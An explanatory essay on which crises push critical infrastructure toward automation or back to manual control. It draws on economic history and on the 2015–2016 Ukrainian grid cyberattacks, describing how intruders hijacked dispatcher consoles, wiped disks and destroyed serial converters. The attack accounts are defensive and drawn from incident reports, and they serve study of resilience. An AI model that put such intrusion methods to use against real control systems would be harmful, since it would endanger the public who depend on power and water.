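# Which crises push critical infrastructure toward automation and which push it back to manual human control

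## Automation and human control in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly endanger a society, such as power, water, transport, communications, food and hospitals. Most of these services are partly automated, meaning that machines do much of the routine work without a person deciding or carrying out each step, while people set targets, monitor the systems, approve some actions and make repairs. Some crises push managers to automate more of this work, and others push them back to manual control. A strike or a pandemic can empty a control room whose equipment still works, as the walkout of most US air traffic controllers threatened to do in 1981. Managers then look for machines to do the missing people's work. A cyberattack can leave a control room fully staffed but unable to see what the equipment is doing. In Ukraine in December 2015, intruders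 into power companies' networks blinded the operators "in every way possible", in the words of one investigator in Insurance Journal (2016). After such an attack, managers need people to take over from the machines, often by driving out to the equipment and operating it by hand.

"Human control" can refer to several quite different arrangements that are easy to confuse. The example of a single circuit breaker is enough to show how they differ.

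### One breaker in one substation

A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current on a high-voltage line. It is housed in a substation, a yard where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Many substations are normally unstaffed. *Substation Circuit Breaker SCADA Cut-Over* (Stokes, 2018) describes how a field crew and a power dispatcher moved one breaker in a 1950s substation from an old control system to a new one. To open the breaker, the dispatcher sends a command from a console over fibre-optic lines to a network hub in the substation, which passes it to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer wired to the breaker. The breaker's status, open or closed, is sent back along the same route.

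This chain is an example of supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), the system through which a control room monitors and operates distant equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same layout in water distribution, sewage collection, pipelines and railways, with a pump or valve in place of the breaker. SCADA is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

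In Stokes's account, field crews cut the power to the breaker's control circuit, physically locked the supply so that nobody could accidentally switch it back on, and moved the cables to a new remote terminal unit (RTU). When they restored power, the dispatcher could not reach the RTU. Test messages reached the hub, so the fibre was sound, but somebody had to change the settings of one port. Until then, the dispatcher could not monitor or operate the breaker, even though it was working. An attacker can deliberately cause the same condition in many substations at once.

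The substation also contains protective relays. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the breaker when it detects a fault such as a short circuit, and it can do so without instructions from the control centre. Thompson, an engineer at a relay manufacturer, writes in *The Power of Modern Relays Enables Fundamental Changes in Protection and Control* that a power system can do without automation, metering and remote control, but not without protection. Thompson treats protection as separate from automation, but a relay that opens a breaker without a human decision is automation by the ordinary definition.

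### Four ways to run the breaker

Under full automation, the breaker operates without a human decision. The relay is the simplest example, and Stokes describes a slower one. The breaker needs gas at a certain pressure to interrupt a current reliably. If some of the gas leaks out, a contact in the pressure gauge closes and alerts the dispatcher, leaving the decision to a person. If the pressure keeps falling, a second contact closes, and the RTU uses other devices to cut the breaker off from the grid, locks it out and notifies the dispatcher, without waiting for a decision. People are left out partly because some control loops repeat within milliseconds, and Stouffer and colleagues note that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably.

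A remotely operated substation is unstaffed, like an automated one, but its breaker does not move until a dispatcher sends a command. Remote operation works only while the console, the fibre, the hub and the remote terminal unit (RTU) are all working.

Isolation means cutting control systems off from outside networks while the automation inside them keeps running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with US and other partners, distinguishes it from physical separation, in which the control network shares no switches, routers or other active equipment with any other network. An operator can isolate physically in an emergency only if it has built this separation beforehand. In the guidance's example, a fictitious electricity transmission company first stops remote workers from reaching the control systems, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next it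 cuts every link between office and control networks, then the less important links to other control networks, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. During most of these steps, the relay can still trip the breaker, and a dispatcher whose console is inside the boundary can still open it.

When a utility isolates its systems, staff will most likely have to complete by hand any automated process that used to cross the boundary with outside systems, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned in earlier advice. For example, the utility might keep its substations automatic while its staff read figures to a neighbouring utility over the telephone.

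Manual operation means that people work the equipment directly, usually on site, without the normal control software. For example, a lineman goes to a breaker and opens it there. What engineers call local control is broader. Thompson counts any command that starts inside the substation as local, including one from a computer. In newer designs, the local computer, the front panel and the SCADA link may all work through a single relay. If that relay fails, a crew sent to take over may find that the buttons do nothing, so Thompson recommends that such designs include pushbuttons that do not depend on the relay's logic. A crew can do the dispatcher's job during manual operation, but the utility still relies on automatic relays to respond to short circuits, because nobody can notice one and open a breaker by hand in time.

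### Where a person must act

A human chokepoint is a step that cannot go ahead unless a person acts or agrees. Each of the four arrangements treats it differently:

| Arrangement | What moves the breaker | Human chokepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | A relay or RTU, on its own programming | None |
| Remote operation | The dispatcher, through SCADA | One, at the console |
| Isolation | As before, inside the boundary | The existing ones, plus new ones where data used to cross the boundary automatically |
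| Manual operation | A field crew on site | One at each switching step, though relays still trip the breaker without one |

The same breaker can be under both automatic and manual control within a minute, when it opens by itself on a fault and then stays open until a dispatcher closes it. It therefore makes more sense to ask which actions need a person than whether the system as a whole involves people.

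Writers on AI distinguish a human "in the loop", without whose input the system cannot act, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Only the human in the loop is a chokepoint, because if the person on the loop is ill, distracted or looking at a screen that shows false data, the action goes ahead anyway. IT Revolution, a trade publisher, matches humans in the loop to high-risk tasks and humans on the loop to lower-risk ones.

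Some points of human control are easier for an intruder to get past than others. The dispatcher's console may require only a login, so an intruder with the right password can get in from another country. Operating a breaker by hand requires a person in the substation yard. This makes manual operation valuable in a cyberattack, but also expensive, because somebody has to drive there.

Manual fallback means the staff, skills, equipment and plans needed to keep a service going by hand when its automation fails. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners ask operators to practise manual running and to routinely test the standby systems and recovery plans behind it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a stricter standard.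 It counts a fallback as real only if there are explicit triggers for handing control back to people, operators know who can shut off the AI, crews have drilled the changeover, and leaders have watched a team keep the system within its limits without AI. The essay offers only "hints" from chemical plants and healthcare that existing fallbacks fall short of this standard, but the standard is sensible however many fail to meet it.

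### What a crisis takes away first

In a worker-shortage crisis, such as a pandemic, a strike or mobilisation for war, the breakers, relays and SCADA links still work, but there are no operators at the console, or only exhausted ones. In a control-system crisis, operators can no longer use the automation or no longer trust it. A system they can't trust may well be worse than one they can't use, since a dead screen is at least obvious. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises operators to assume, when planning, that the control system is actively working against safe operation.

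Other crises leave operators too little time to decide. Stouffer and colleagues describe one that starts with a fault in the microwave network carrying a transmission company's SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. The imbalance sets off failures across the grid, and the blackout reaches water treatment plants and pipelines. Even with every operator at work, the failure can spread faster than they can confer.

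That sequence starts as a loss of control and ends as a loss of time, and many real events will involve more than one kind of loss. A control-system crisis can become a worker shortage almost at once, because one dispatcher can operate many substations from a console but a crew can work at only one at a time. The remedies can also conflict. A pandemic gives a utility reason to let dispatchers work from home, but the first step of the Australian example plan is to cut off remote workers' access to the control systems. War may bring all three losses together. In May 2026 CISA announced an initiative called CI Fortify. According to *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary for its clients, the initiative directs operators to prepare for a conflict in which attackers target control networks while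 communications are failing. Mobilisation could reduce the number of field workers at the same time.

AI could contribute to a control-system crisis by helping attackers, but a utility's own AI can also go wrong with no attacker involved. Advanced AI is already adding to attackers' capability, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, lists risks that include process models drifting over time and safety processes being bypassed. If a model drifts, operators might not have a clear point at which to stop trusting it.

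### Hours, months and years

In the first hours and days of a crisis, there is no time to install a new system or train a new crew, so the response depends on who is on shift and what they already know how to do. CISA calls a quick return to manual control vital in the immediate aftermath of an incident.

Over the following months, the problem becomes keeping services running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months. CISA's CI Fortify guidance gives a period of "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported, and CISA asks operators to practise switching to manual control in case isolation fails. Under this plan, automation keeps running in isolation for as long as possible and manual control is the fallback, which matters for any claim that cyberattacks push infrastructure back to human control.

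Investment after a crisis takes years, and what a utility buys can fix the division of labour between people and machines for a generation. The control system that Stokes's crew replaced was a few decades old, and they tested its successor with several more decades of service in mind. Legal change also takes years and may not come at all. CI Fortify is not binding regulation, though Crowell & Moring expect regulators, insurers and litigants to refer to it after an incident.

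Evidence from one period after a crisis is a poor guide to the others. Suppose a utility loses its SCADA system, runs by hand for two days, runs in isolation for two months, and three years later buys a more automated system with better security. Someone who looks only at the first week will conclude that crises restore human control, while someone who looks only at the third year will conclude that they increase automation.

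### Three views and four questions

There are three views on how crises affect automation. The first is that losing workers leads to automation, because employers who cannot find people buy machines, and the jobs do not come back. The second is that attacks on control systems bring people back, because operators who cannot trust their software need someone at the equipment. The third is that crises expose people as too slow or too error-prone, so even an attack may end with machines making more of the decisions. Which view is right depends partly on how quickly machines can replace missing workers. If it takes years, most strikes and epidemics will be over before the machines arrive. It also matters whether staff can still run the system by hand, since if they cannot, an attack may create a need for people that nobody can meet. Another question is whether a return to human control lasts once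 the control systems are working again. The last is what kind of crisis an AI crisis would be. One that mainly reduced trust in the machines should strengthen the human chokepoints, but one that mainly left operators less time to act could give them a reason to suspend those chokepoints.

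## The view that losing workers leads to automation

When workers become scarce, employers have to pay the remaining ones more, so a machine that does the same work saves them more money. People who expect shortages to bring automation also argue that many machines are expensive to buy and install but cheap to run, so managers put off buying them until a strike, an epidemic or a war forces them to. The machines then stay, they argue, because returning workers have to compete with the running cost alone, and they usually can't. If this is right, a shortage of a few months could end a system's dependence on those workers for decades.

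### Scarce labour and the return on machines

Economists call the first part of the argument induced innovation. John Hicks argued in 1932 that a rise in the relative price of one input spurs inventors to find ways of using less of it. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea to explain why American manufacturers took up machinery faster than British ones in the 19th century. American labour was scarcer and more expensive, so employers there gained more by replacing it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) traces this history and adds the economic historian Robert Allen's example of the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where it saved its owner less.

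A weakness of the argument is that a shortage of workers also leaves fewer people to use new equipment and cuts the profits that would have paid for it. In the most common models of economic growth, these effects are strong enough that scarce labour slows the adoption of new technology.

Acemoglu works out when each result holds. Suppose a firm's output is G(L, Z, θ), where L is labour, Z is everything else it uses, such as land, and θ is its level of technology, which costs C(θ). The firm raises θ until the last unit adds as much to output as it costs. If L then falls, the firm will want more technology only if having fewer workers raises what that last unit adds to output, which means ∂²G/∂L∂θ is negative. Equivalently, better technology reduces what one more worker would add. Acemoglu calls such technology strongly labour saving. If the derivative is positive, the technology is strongly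 labour complementary, and a labour shortage discourages it.

An electricity company that loses half its line crews needs fewer bucket trucks, but it has more use for switches that a dispatcher can operate remotely, because each one saves a crew a drive. The same shortage can therefore speed up one kind of investment and slow down another, and Acemoglu shows that this can also happen across whole industries. Machines that take over a worker's task tend to be labour saving, as the remote switches are, so the argument that a shortage encourages investment is more plausible for automation than for technology in general.

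Even then, the firm doesn't necessarily gain. In Acemoglu's simplest case, competitive firms choose their own technology, and a small shift towards machines after a shortage has no effect on output net of the technology's cost, because the firms could have made the shift earlier and had no reason to. On this account, automation after a crisis mostly limits the damage.

### When the fixed cost is worth paying

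A calculation with invented figures shows how a crisis could change a manager's decision. Suppose a water company could automate the night shift at its treatment plants. The machine would cost $2.0m a year, including repayments on the purchase, and save $1.44m a year in wages, so on wages alone it would lose money. But it would also prevent the $10m loss that a serious staff shortage would cause. Its yearly benefit is therefore $1.44m plus the chance of a shortage in any one year multiplied by $10m.

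| Invented case | Wages saved | Expected shortage loss avoided | Total benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance of a shortage | $1.44m | $0.10m | $1.54m | $2.0m |
| 10% yearly chance | $1.44m | $1.00m | $2.44m | $2.0m |
| 10% yearly chance, with a third of the replaced staff kept on | $0.96m | $1.00m | $1.96m | $2.0m |

The machine becomes worth buying when the chance of a shortage reaches 5.6% a year. After an epidemic, or a walkout like the air traffic controllers' in 1981, a manager might raise their estimate of that chance from 1% to 10% and buy the machine even if wages hadn't changed. If the estimate stayed at 1%, wages would have to rise by about 32% before the manager bought it. The argument is therefore strongest for services that cannot stop, because an interruption costs them much more than automation would save in wages.

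The calculation changes once the company owns the machine. Suppose that $1.6m of the yearly cost repays the purchase and installation, which the company owes whether or not it uses the machine, and only $0.4m is for running it. If fears of a shortage fade and the estimate drops back to 1%, the machine is still worth $1.54m a year and costs $0.4m to run, so the company keeps it. When the machine wears out, a replacement would again cost the full $2.0m a year. At a 1% risk, the company would then go back to hiring people if anybody still knew the job, which is doubtful because control equipment can last for decades.

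A critical infrastructure company that wants a manual fallback must also keep paying some of the workers the machine replaced. The last row of the table shows that keeping a third of them is enough to make the machine a losing purchase, even at a 10% risk of shortage. The calculation also leaves out failures of the machine itself. If automating the plants exposed the company to a cyberattack that would cost another $10m, a 4.4% yearly chance of that attack would wipe out the whole gain at the 10% risk of shortage. A manager who has just been through a staff shortage will probably be thinking about shortages rather than cyberattacks.

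### Farms that lost their workers

Economists can test the argument by comparing places that suddenly lost workers with similar places that didn't. Two such studies are about American farms, which are critical infrastructure because they are part of the food supply.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters in the region depended on low-paid black workers. The Red Cross housed many victims in camps that local planters effectively controlled, where guards beat people who tried to leave and forced others to work. Many black families moved away when they could. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee by the share of their land that flooded, allowing for differences between states and for conditions before the flood. Between 1920 and 1930 the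 black share of the population fell by about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others.

Planters started to look at machinery almost at once. In November 1927 a trade journal reported that farm-machinery salesmen were busy in districts where most families had left. But Hornbeck and Naidu find no clear difference in the value of farm equipment between flooded and unflooded counties in 1930. By 1940 the value was roughly 46% to 81% higher in flooded counties (0.38 to 0.59 log points), depending on which other county characteristics the calculation accounts for.

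The gap in machinery between flooded and unflooded counties opened slowly and kept widening, which suggests that the new machinery wasn't simply replacing equipment destroyed by the flood. If it had been, the flooded counties should have bought a lot immediately and the others should have caught up later. Counties near other large southern rivers, which didn't flood, showed no similar change. New Deal farm programmes may also have pushed tenants off the land in the 1930s, but the result holds when Hornbeck and Naidu account for New Deal spending in each county. Their estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are harder to tie to the flood, because so much else had changed by then.

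Part of the delay probably came from the cotton harvest, which still required a large crew. A tractor could prepare the ground and help with planting, but mechanical pickers became widely available only much later. A planter who had to keep workers for the harvest saved little by replacing them in the spring. Planters also fought to keep their workers, and land values didn't rise sharply when the workers left. This fits Acemoglu's point that firms can automate after a shortage without being better off.

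The second study, *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017), found a much faster response. Between 1942 and 1964 the United States brought in Mexican farm workers, known as braceros, on seasonal contracts. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration made braceros more expensive in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964, hoping to improve pay and employment for domestic farm workers. The study measured how heavily each state had relied on Mexican workers in 1955, then compared wages and employment before and after 1964 in states that had relied on them a lot, a little or not at all.

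Clemens and colleagues found no detectable gain in wages or jobs for domestic workers. Their model predicts that, in a state where braceros had been 30% of seasonal workers, wages would have risen by about 12% if growers had gone on farming exactly as before, and by about 3% if growers could buy more of the equipment they already used but not switch to new methods. The data rule out both figures.

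California's tomato growers help explain why. A harvesting machine that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought it. They adopted it rapidly as soon as the braceros were gone. In Ohio, where the policy didn't affect the tomato harvest, growers made no such switch. Cotton growers also had machines available, and sugar beet growers had some. Growers of most other crops that relied on braceros, such as lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, had no comparable machine. Output fell substantially and for years in five of the six such crops that the economists tracked.

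Clemens and colleagues call their evidence on mechanisation suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on wages. Still, the pattern across crops is hard to explain without the machines. It suggests that a labour shortage speeds up the purchase of existing machines but has much less effect where the machines have yet to be invented. Growers without a machine could plant something else, an option that an electricity company doesn't have when it loses its dispatchers.

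The growers also had warning, because braceros became more expensive almost three years before the programme ended. When it ended, growers knew that the workers weren't coming back. A manager in the second week of an epidemic doesn't know how many staff will fall ill or how soon they will return, so a sudden crisis is probably less favourable to automation than the tomato harvest suggests.

### The switch to dial telephones

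In early telephone exchanges, an operator had to connect every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By the 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up over half of its workforce. In April 1919 operators in New England went on strike. That November, in Norfolk, Virginia, an AT&T subsidiary installed the company's first dial telephones, which let callers make local calls without an operator.

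*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives good reasons to doubt that the strike, which came straight after a world war, drove AT&T to automate, despite the timing. Almon Strowger had invented mechanical switching in 1889, and a few small independent companies used it first. AT&T's early trials neither saved much money nor improved the service, but its engineers tested automatic systems almost continuously from 1907. In 1916, before the United States entered the war, one of them told a company conference that AT&T had to go ahead with machine switching. In 1917, about two years before the New England operators walked out, AT&T advised its subsidiaries to adopt it in large cities with several exchanges, and its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

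Norfolk is also far from New England, and seven months was a short time to prepare a city for dial service. The telephone company had to rewire its exchange, give out new telephones and directories, and teach customers to dial. It probably started planning before the strike, although only the date of the equipment order could prove that.

Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on the size of the network. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so an exchange area with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators in large cities had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names, and AT&T needed more and better operators.

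AT&T faced a shortage of workers, and its records give the limited supply of operators and their rising wages as reasons for automating, but the company's own growth had caused much of the shortage. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities and found that size best predicted which ones automated early. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least begun to automate, against 31% of those ranked from 101st to 500th. Cities where more young women already had jobs, and where operators should therefore have been harder to hire, were no more likely to automate. However, a comparison between cities can't detect something that affected all of them at once, so the war or the strike may still have sped up automation across the company.

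AT&T took almost 60 years to automate the connection of calls. If labour had been the main obstacle, it should have automated quickly once it had a working machine. Operators timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, and callers asked them for an exchange by name, which could not be entered on a dial with only numbers. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the numbers. Its prices depended on its costs, so changes in how it connected calls also involved regulators.

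Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show this difficulty. A firm carries out several activities, each of which depends on one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating either an activity or the shared task cuts the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same method for both, manual or automatic, saves β. If each activity has a basic cost of 1, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 (again, invented figures), an activity done entirely by hand costs 0.80, because the methods match. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.85. Automating everything lowers it to 0.50, but the firm must then pay for new equipment throughout the business. Managers in a crisis are usually trying to fill one gap quickly, but in this example automating one task alone raises costs.

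Feigenbaum and Gross report that the Second World War slowed the spread of AT&T's dial service, as the Depression had done, even though the war took far more people out of civilian work than any telephone strike. Dial reached 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978. Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976, and Australia closed its last in 1991.

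War and labour trouble may have strengthened the case for dial telephones inside AT&T, whose 1917 advice listed the severity of the "labor problem" as one factor to consider, but they didn't determine when the company switched. AT&T had already decided to automate its large exchanges, and its pace after 1919 depended mostly on the size of each city and how well the equipment worked.

Dial also replaced fewer operators than AT&T's engineers had expected. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half. Routine local calls no longer needed an operator, but long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which were harder to handle, still did. The operators who stayed were older on average than those before them.

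### After COVID-19

No large workforce in these cases came back to find machines in its place. Few of the families who left the flooded counties seem to have returned, the government shut the braceros out for good, and AT&T's shortage grew along with its network. The claim that machines stay after workers return is therefore the least tested part of the argument. The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test because many of the workers who stopped working in 2020 later came back.

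None of these studies measured what employers bought in response to the pandemic, and forecasts from 2020 are no substitute for that evidence. Total sales of robots or software since then wouldn't isolate the effect of losing workers, because the pandemic also closed businesses and changed what customers wanted. A convincing study would compare employers that lost many workers with similar ones that lost few, as Hornbeck and Naidu did with counties, and then check which machines were still running once staffing had recovered. It might also need more time, since the flooded counties showed no clear difference in equipment after three years but a large one after thirteen, and only six years have passed since 2020. In their July 2023 revision, Feigenbaum and Gross still described the impact of robots and AI as limited so far, but they were commenting on the technology in general and had not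 measured pandemic spending.

For infrastructure, such a study would also have to distinguish software that makes a dispatcher's decisions from software that lets the dispatcher work from home, because the two look alike in a company's accounts. Only the first removes the company's dependence on the dispatcher. Remote-work software keeps that dependence and gives intruders another way to reach the dispatcher's controls.

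## The view that attacks on control systems bring people back

On 23 December 2015, intruders used remote-access software to cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The companies restored it by sending people to the substations. Those who expect cyberattacks to bring back human control often cite this case. They argue that an intruder can take over any control connected to a network, so operators need people, or very simple equipment, at the most important points.

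### Three control rooms

The companies were the regional distributors Chernivtsioblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Prykarpattyaoblenergo. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), at about 3:30 p.m. dispatchers at Chernivtsioblenergo saw their cursors move by themselves and open one breaker after another. At about the same time, intruders opened breakers at Kyivoblenergo by sending commands directly to its control software from outside. Half an hour later, the cursors began to move at Prykarpattyaoblenergo.

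CISA reported, after a US government team interviewed the companies' staff, that dispatchers could watch their cursors move but could not intervene because the intruders had disabled their keyboards and mice. Several people were operating the breakers remotely with genuine login details. No automatic system had made a bad decision. A person still had to command each breaker to open, but the intruders had taken over the console used to give those commands.

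CISA put the number of affected substations at more than 50. An earlier public count of 27 must have been too low, since Kyivoblenergo alone had reported losing 30. The US team could not examine the technical evidence itself, so its figure depends on what the companies said, though documents and many separate interviews supported their account.

The intruders took several steps to stop dispatchers from closing the breakers again as soon as they got their consoles back. They changed passwords, which kept staff out of important systems during the recovery. On machines used by managers, finance staff and control-room operators, they ran a program called KillDisk, which erased files and the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up. At one company, half an hour before opening the first breaker, they set the main data centre's backup power supply to shut down several hours later. When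 the computers restarted, KillDisk took full effect.

The intruders also overwrote the built-in software of the converters, small devices that pass the control room's commands to the equipment in a substation. After that, even a dispatcher with a working console could not have sent commands to those substations. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written for the North American electricity industry, calls this "blowing the bridges". Not even the manufacturer could repair the converters, so the companies had to buy new ones.

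The attackers also targeted the telephones. One company lost its internal lines to regional offices and substations. At Kyivoblenergo, thousands of fake calls put the call centre out of action for three hours. E-ISAC's specialists think the main purpose of the calls was to frustrate customers, but CISA reported that they also made it harder for the company to coordinate its response. A company that has lost its control screens depends on its telephones to find out where the power is off and to direct its crews.

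### Restoring power by hand

The operators first took their SCADA systems offline. This kept the intruders from using them to open more breakers, but the dispatchers also gave up their remaining remote control.

The companies then sent engineers to the substations to find the breakers that the intruders had opened and close them using Soviet-era manual controls. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the recovery to "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go", E&E News reported. The breakers still worked, and Idaho National Laboratory found that the intruders had destroyed very little apart from the converters and some hard drives. Power was back within about six hours, and Kyivoblenergo initially reported an outage of only three hours.

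None of the companies had a plan for an attacker taking over their control systems. CISA attributed their quick recovery to their experience of running the network by hand, and warned that American infrastructure, which generally relied more on automation, would need a proper plan. The E-ISAC specialists note that automation had also made the companies attractive targets, because an intruder could open breakers remotely at many of their substations. The companies could undo the damage because they still had enough old equipment and people who could use it. A more thoroughly automated company might have been without power for much longer.

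After the three companies restored power, they still lacked remote control. On 25 February 2016, two months after the attack, CISA reported that all three were still running under "constrained operations". It repeated this on 7 March, 75 days after the attack. According to Idaho National Laboratory, this meant that staff were still working the substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely. The laboratory does not say when this ended.

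This is good evidence that an attack can bring people back for months. It is weaker evidence of what the companies wanted. They kept working by hand because their remote control was broken, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they would have done so with working converters. Distrust of their equipment may also have delayed a return to remote control. Michael Assante, one of the E-ISAC specialists, asked how a utility could know after an attack that no other malicious software was still hidden in its equipment. Malicious emails of the kind that had reached the companies before the blackout were still turning up on 20 January 2016. Installing new converters would not have ruled out hidden software, and a company that could not rule it out had a reason to keep people at its substations even after the repairs.

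E-ISAC's specialists rated the blackout's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because it affected a small share of the country's consumers for a few hours. But they thought the companies themselves would probably rate it as high or critical. The attack got so much attention because it was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut, and because of the attackers, who the US government said in 2021 were Russian state hackers.

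### Kyiv in December 2016

Almost a year later, at 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, the remote terminal units at the Pivnichna substation just outside Kyiv went offline, and part of the city's north lost power. The three companies attacked in 2015 distributed electricity to homes and businesses, but Pivnichna belonged to Ukrenergo, which ran the high-voltage transmission system. The 330 kV substation supplied Kyiv's distribution network, so a failure there could have spread across the city and beyond.

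Power was back by 1:05 a.m., 72 minutes later. Investigators told C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, that restoring it was easier than in 2015 because the intruders had deactivated the terminal units without destroying them. C4ISRNET did not report whether engineers closed the breakers by hand or remotely, so the second attack is much weaker evidence for a return to manual operation. The 2016 attack hit a more important substation, but power returned sooner, which suggests that the need for people depends on how much equipment an attacker destroys as well as on how important the target is.

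Ukrenergo's engineers also had a harder time working out what had happened. In 2015 some dispatchers could see an intruder moving their cursors, but in 2016 the terminal units stopped responding, which an ordinary equipment failure could also have caused. An operator who isn't sure there has been an attack will be slower to take a control system offline, because doing so unnecessarily could make the grid harder to manage.

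Early reports said that the intruders had used the same malware in both years. In June 2017, however, US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) alerted operators that two security firms, ESET and Dragos, had found a new and highly capable platform for attacking industrial control systems, reportedly used in Ukraine in 2016. If attackers can reuse such a platform elsewhere, later attacks should take less work, and utilities have more reason to prepare for an intruder they fail to keep out.

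### People and simple equipment as a defence

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the general case for bringing people back into control systems 17 months before the first attack in Ukraine. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he argued that the features that make digital systems useful also make them insecure. A network that connects colleagues also lets intruders in. Concentrating control in one place makes an organisation more efficient, but it also increases the damage a single successful attack can do. Software that lets one user do something that once needed several people's approval saves time but removes a safeguard.

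Danzig thought that better defences would help but not solve the problem, because they can never be complete and organisations usually buy less security than they could, since it is expensive and inconvenient. He therefore wanted the government to give up some of the benefits of digital technology in the systems on which national security depends. The report's summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, lists several ways to do this, including stripping systems down so that they do less and have fewer weaknesses, and "integrating humans and other out-of-band (i.e., non-cyber) factors" so that the country does not depend on digital systems alone.

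"Out-of-band" here means outside the network that an attacker might control. As an example of a system that could be stripped down, Danzig asked why office printers needed memory when most staff used them only to print, according to NYU Polytechnic School of Engineering's *Richard Danzig of the Rand Corp. Delivers the Fifth Sloan Foundation Lecture*. He wanted to limit the policy to systems that national security depended on, and advised the government not to regulate the rest.

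In 2015, Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman applied similar reasoning to the electricity grid in "The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure". Roxey ran the cyberthreat-sharing programme at the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, and Bochman was a strategist at Idaho National Laboratory. They wrote that each major piece of grid equipment had come to rely on hundreds of digital devices, which ran on software and contained parts from countless suppliers. They preferred the old analogue relays, which were "as reliable as the day was long". According to E&E News, they suggested more people and backup controls that nobody could reprogram for the most vital parts of the grid.

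One of the three authors remembered a utility worker named Fred who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting when told to. They thought the most important parts of the grid might need workers like Fred again, or controls that could do his job without any outside connection.

An intruder can log in to a terminal unit over the network, but to get past Fred, an attacker has to send someone into the yard or persuade him. Dale Peterson, who runs a consultancy on control-system security, told C4ISRNET that terminal units had until recently been insecure by design. Anyone who could reach one over the network could use its ordinary functions to do whatever they wanted, without finding a flaw in it.

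This matters most when one console operates many substations. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 50 substations and an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over any given one. If the attacker has to break into each separately, and success at one doesn't make success at the next likelier, the company will lose an average of one substation a year. It has a 64% chance of losing at least one in a year, but only about a 0.3% chance of losing five or more. If a single console controls all 50 and the attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking it over, the average loss is still one substation a year. The company will have losses less often, but it now has a 2% chance each year of losing all 50 together.

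Dependence on a single console is visible on a diagram, but other dependencies, such as the same faulty component in every substation, are harder to see. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that complexity in digital systems generally is "the enemy of security" because it hides how parts depend on one another. This argument supports the preference for simple equipment as well as for human control.

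Analogue devices and human operators are different remedies, however. An analogue relay is still automation, so a utility that replaces programmable relays with analogue ones after an attack makes its equipment harder to hack without restoring any step that depends on a person. Danzig also grouped the two, as "Analog & Humans", on a slide for an August 2015 talk in which he advised his audience to presume that critical systems were vulnerable. Both proposals are for controls that an attacker cannot reach through a network, and people are only one way to provide them.

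People also have weaknesses. Danzig's slides list insiders, careless handling of passwords and strangers who talk staff into helping them. Fred was useful to a dispatcher because he did what he was told, but he might also have obeyed anyone who sounded like a dispatcher. The Ukrainian intruders interfered with telephones as well as computers, and a crew that cannot ring the control room has no easy way to check an instruction. A person in the yard is a stronger safeguard if they know enough about the network to question a strange order.

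### The dispute over manual controls in 2016

The Ukrainian recovery led some American utility executives and politicians to ask whether their own grid had given up too much manual control. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large investor-owned utilities, told E&E News that the industry had rushed into automation over about 15 years, "almost blind" to the security risks. Senator Jim Risch co-sponsored a bill to have national laboratories test analogue controls as a defence against remote attack.

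Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward". He thought companies should look to new technology, with better patches and more secure code, instead of reviving old equipment.

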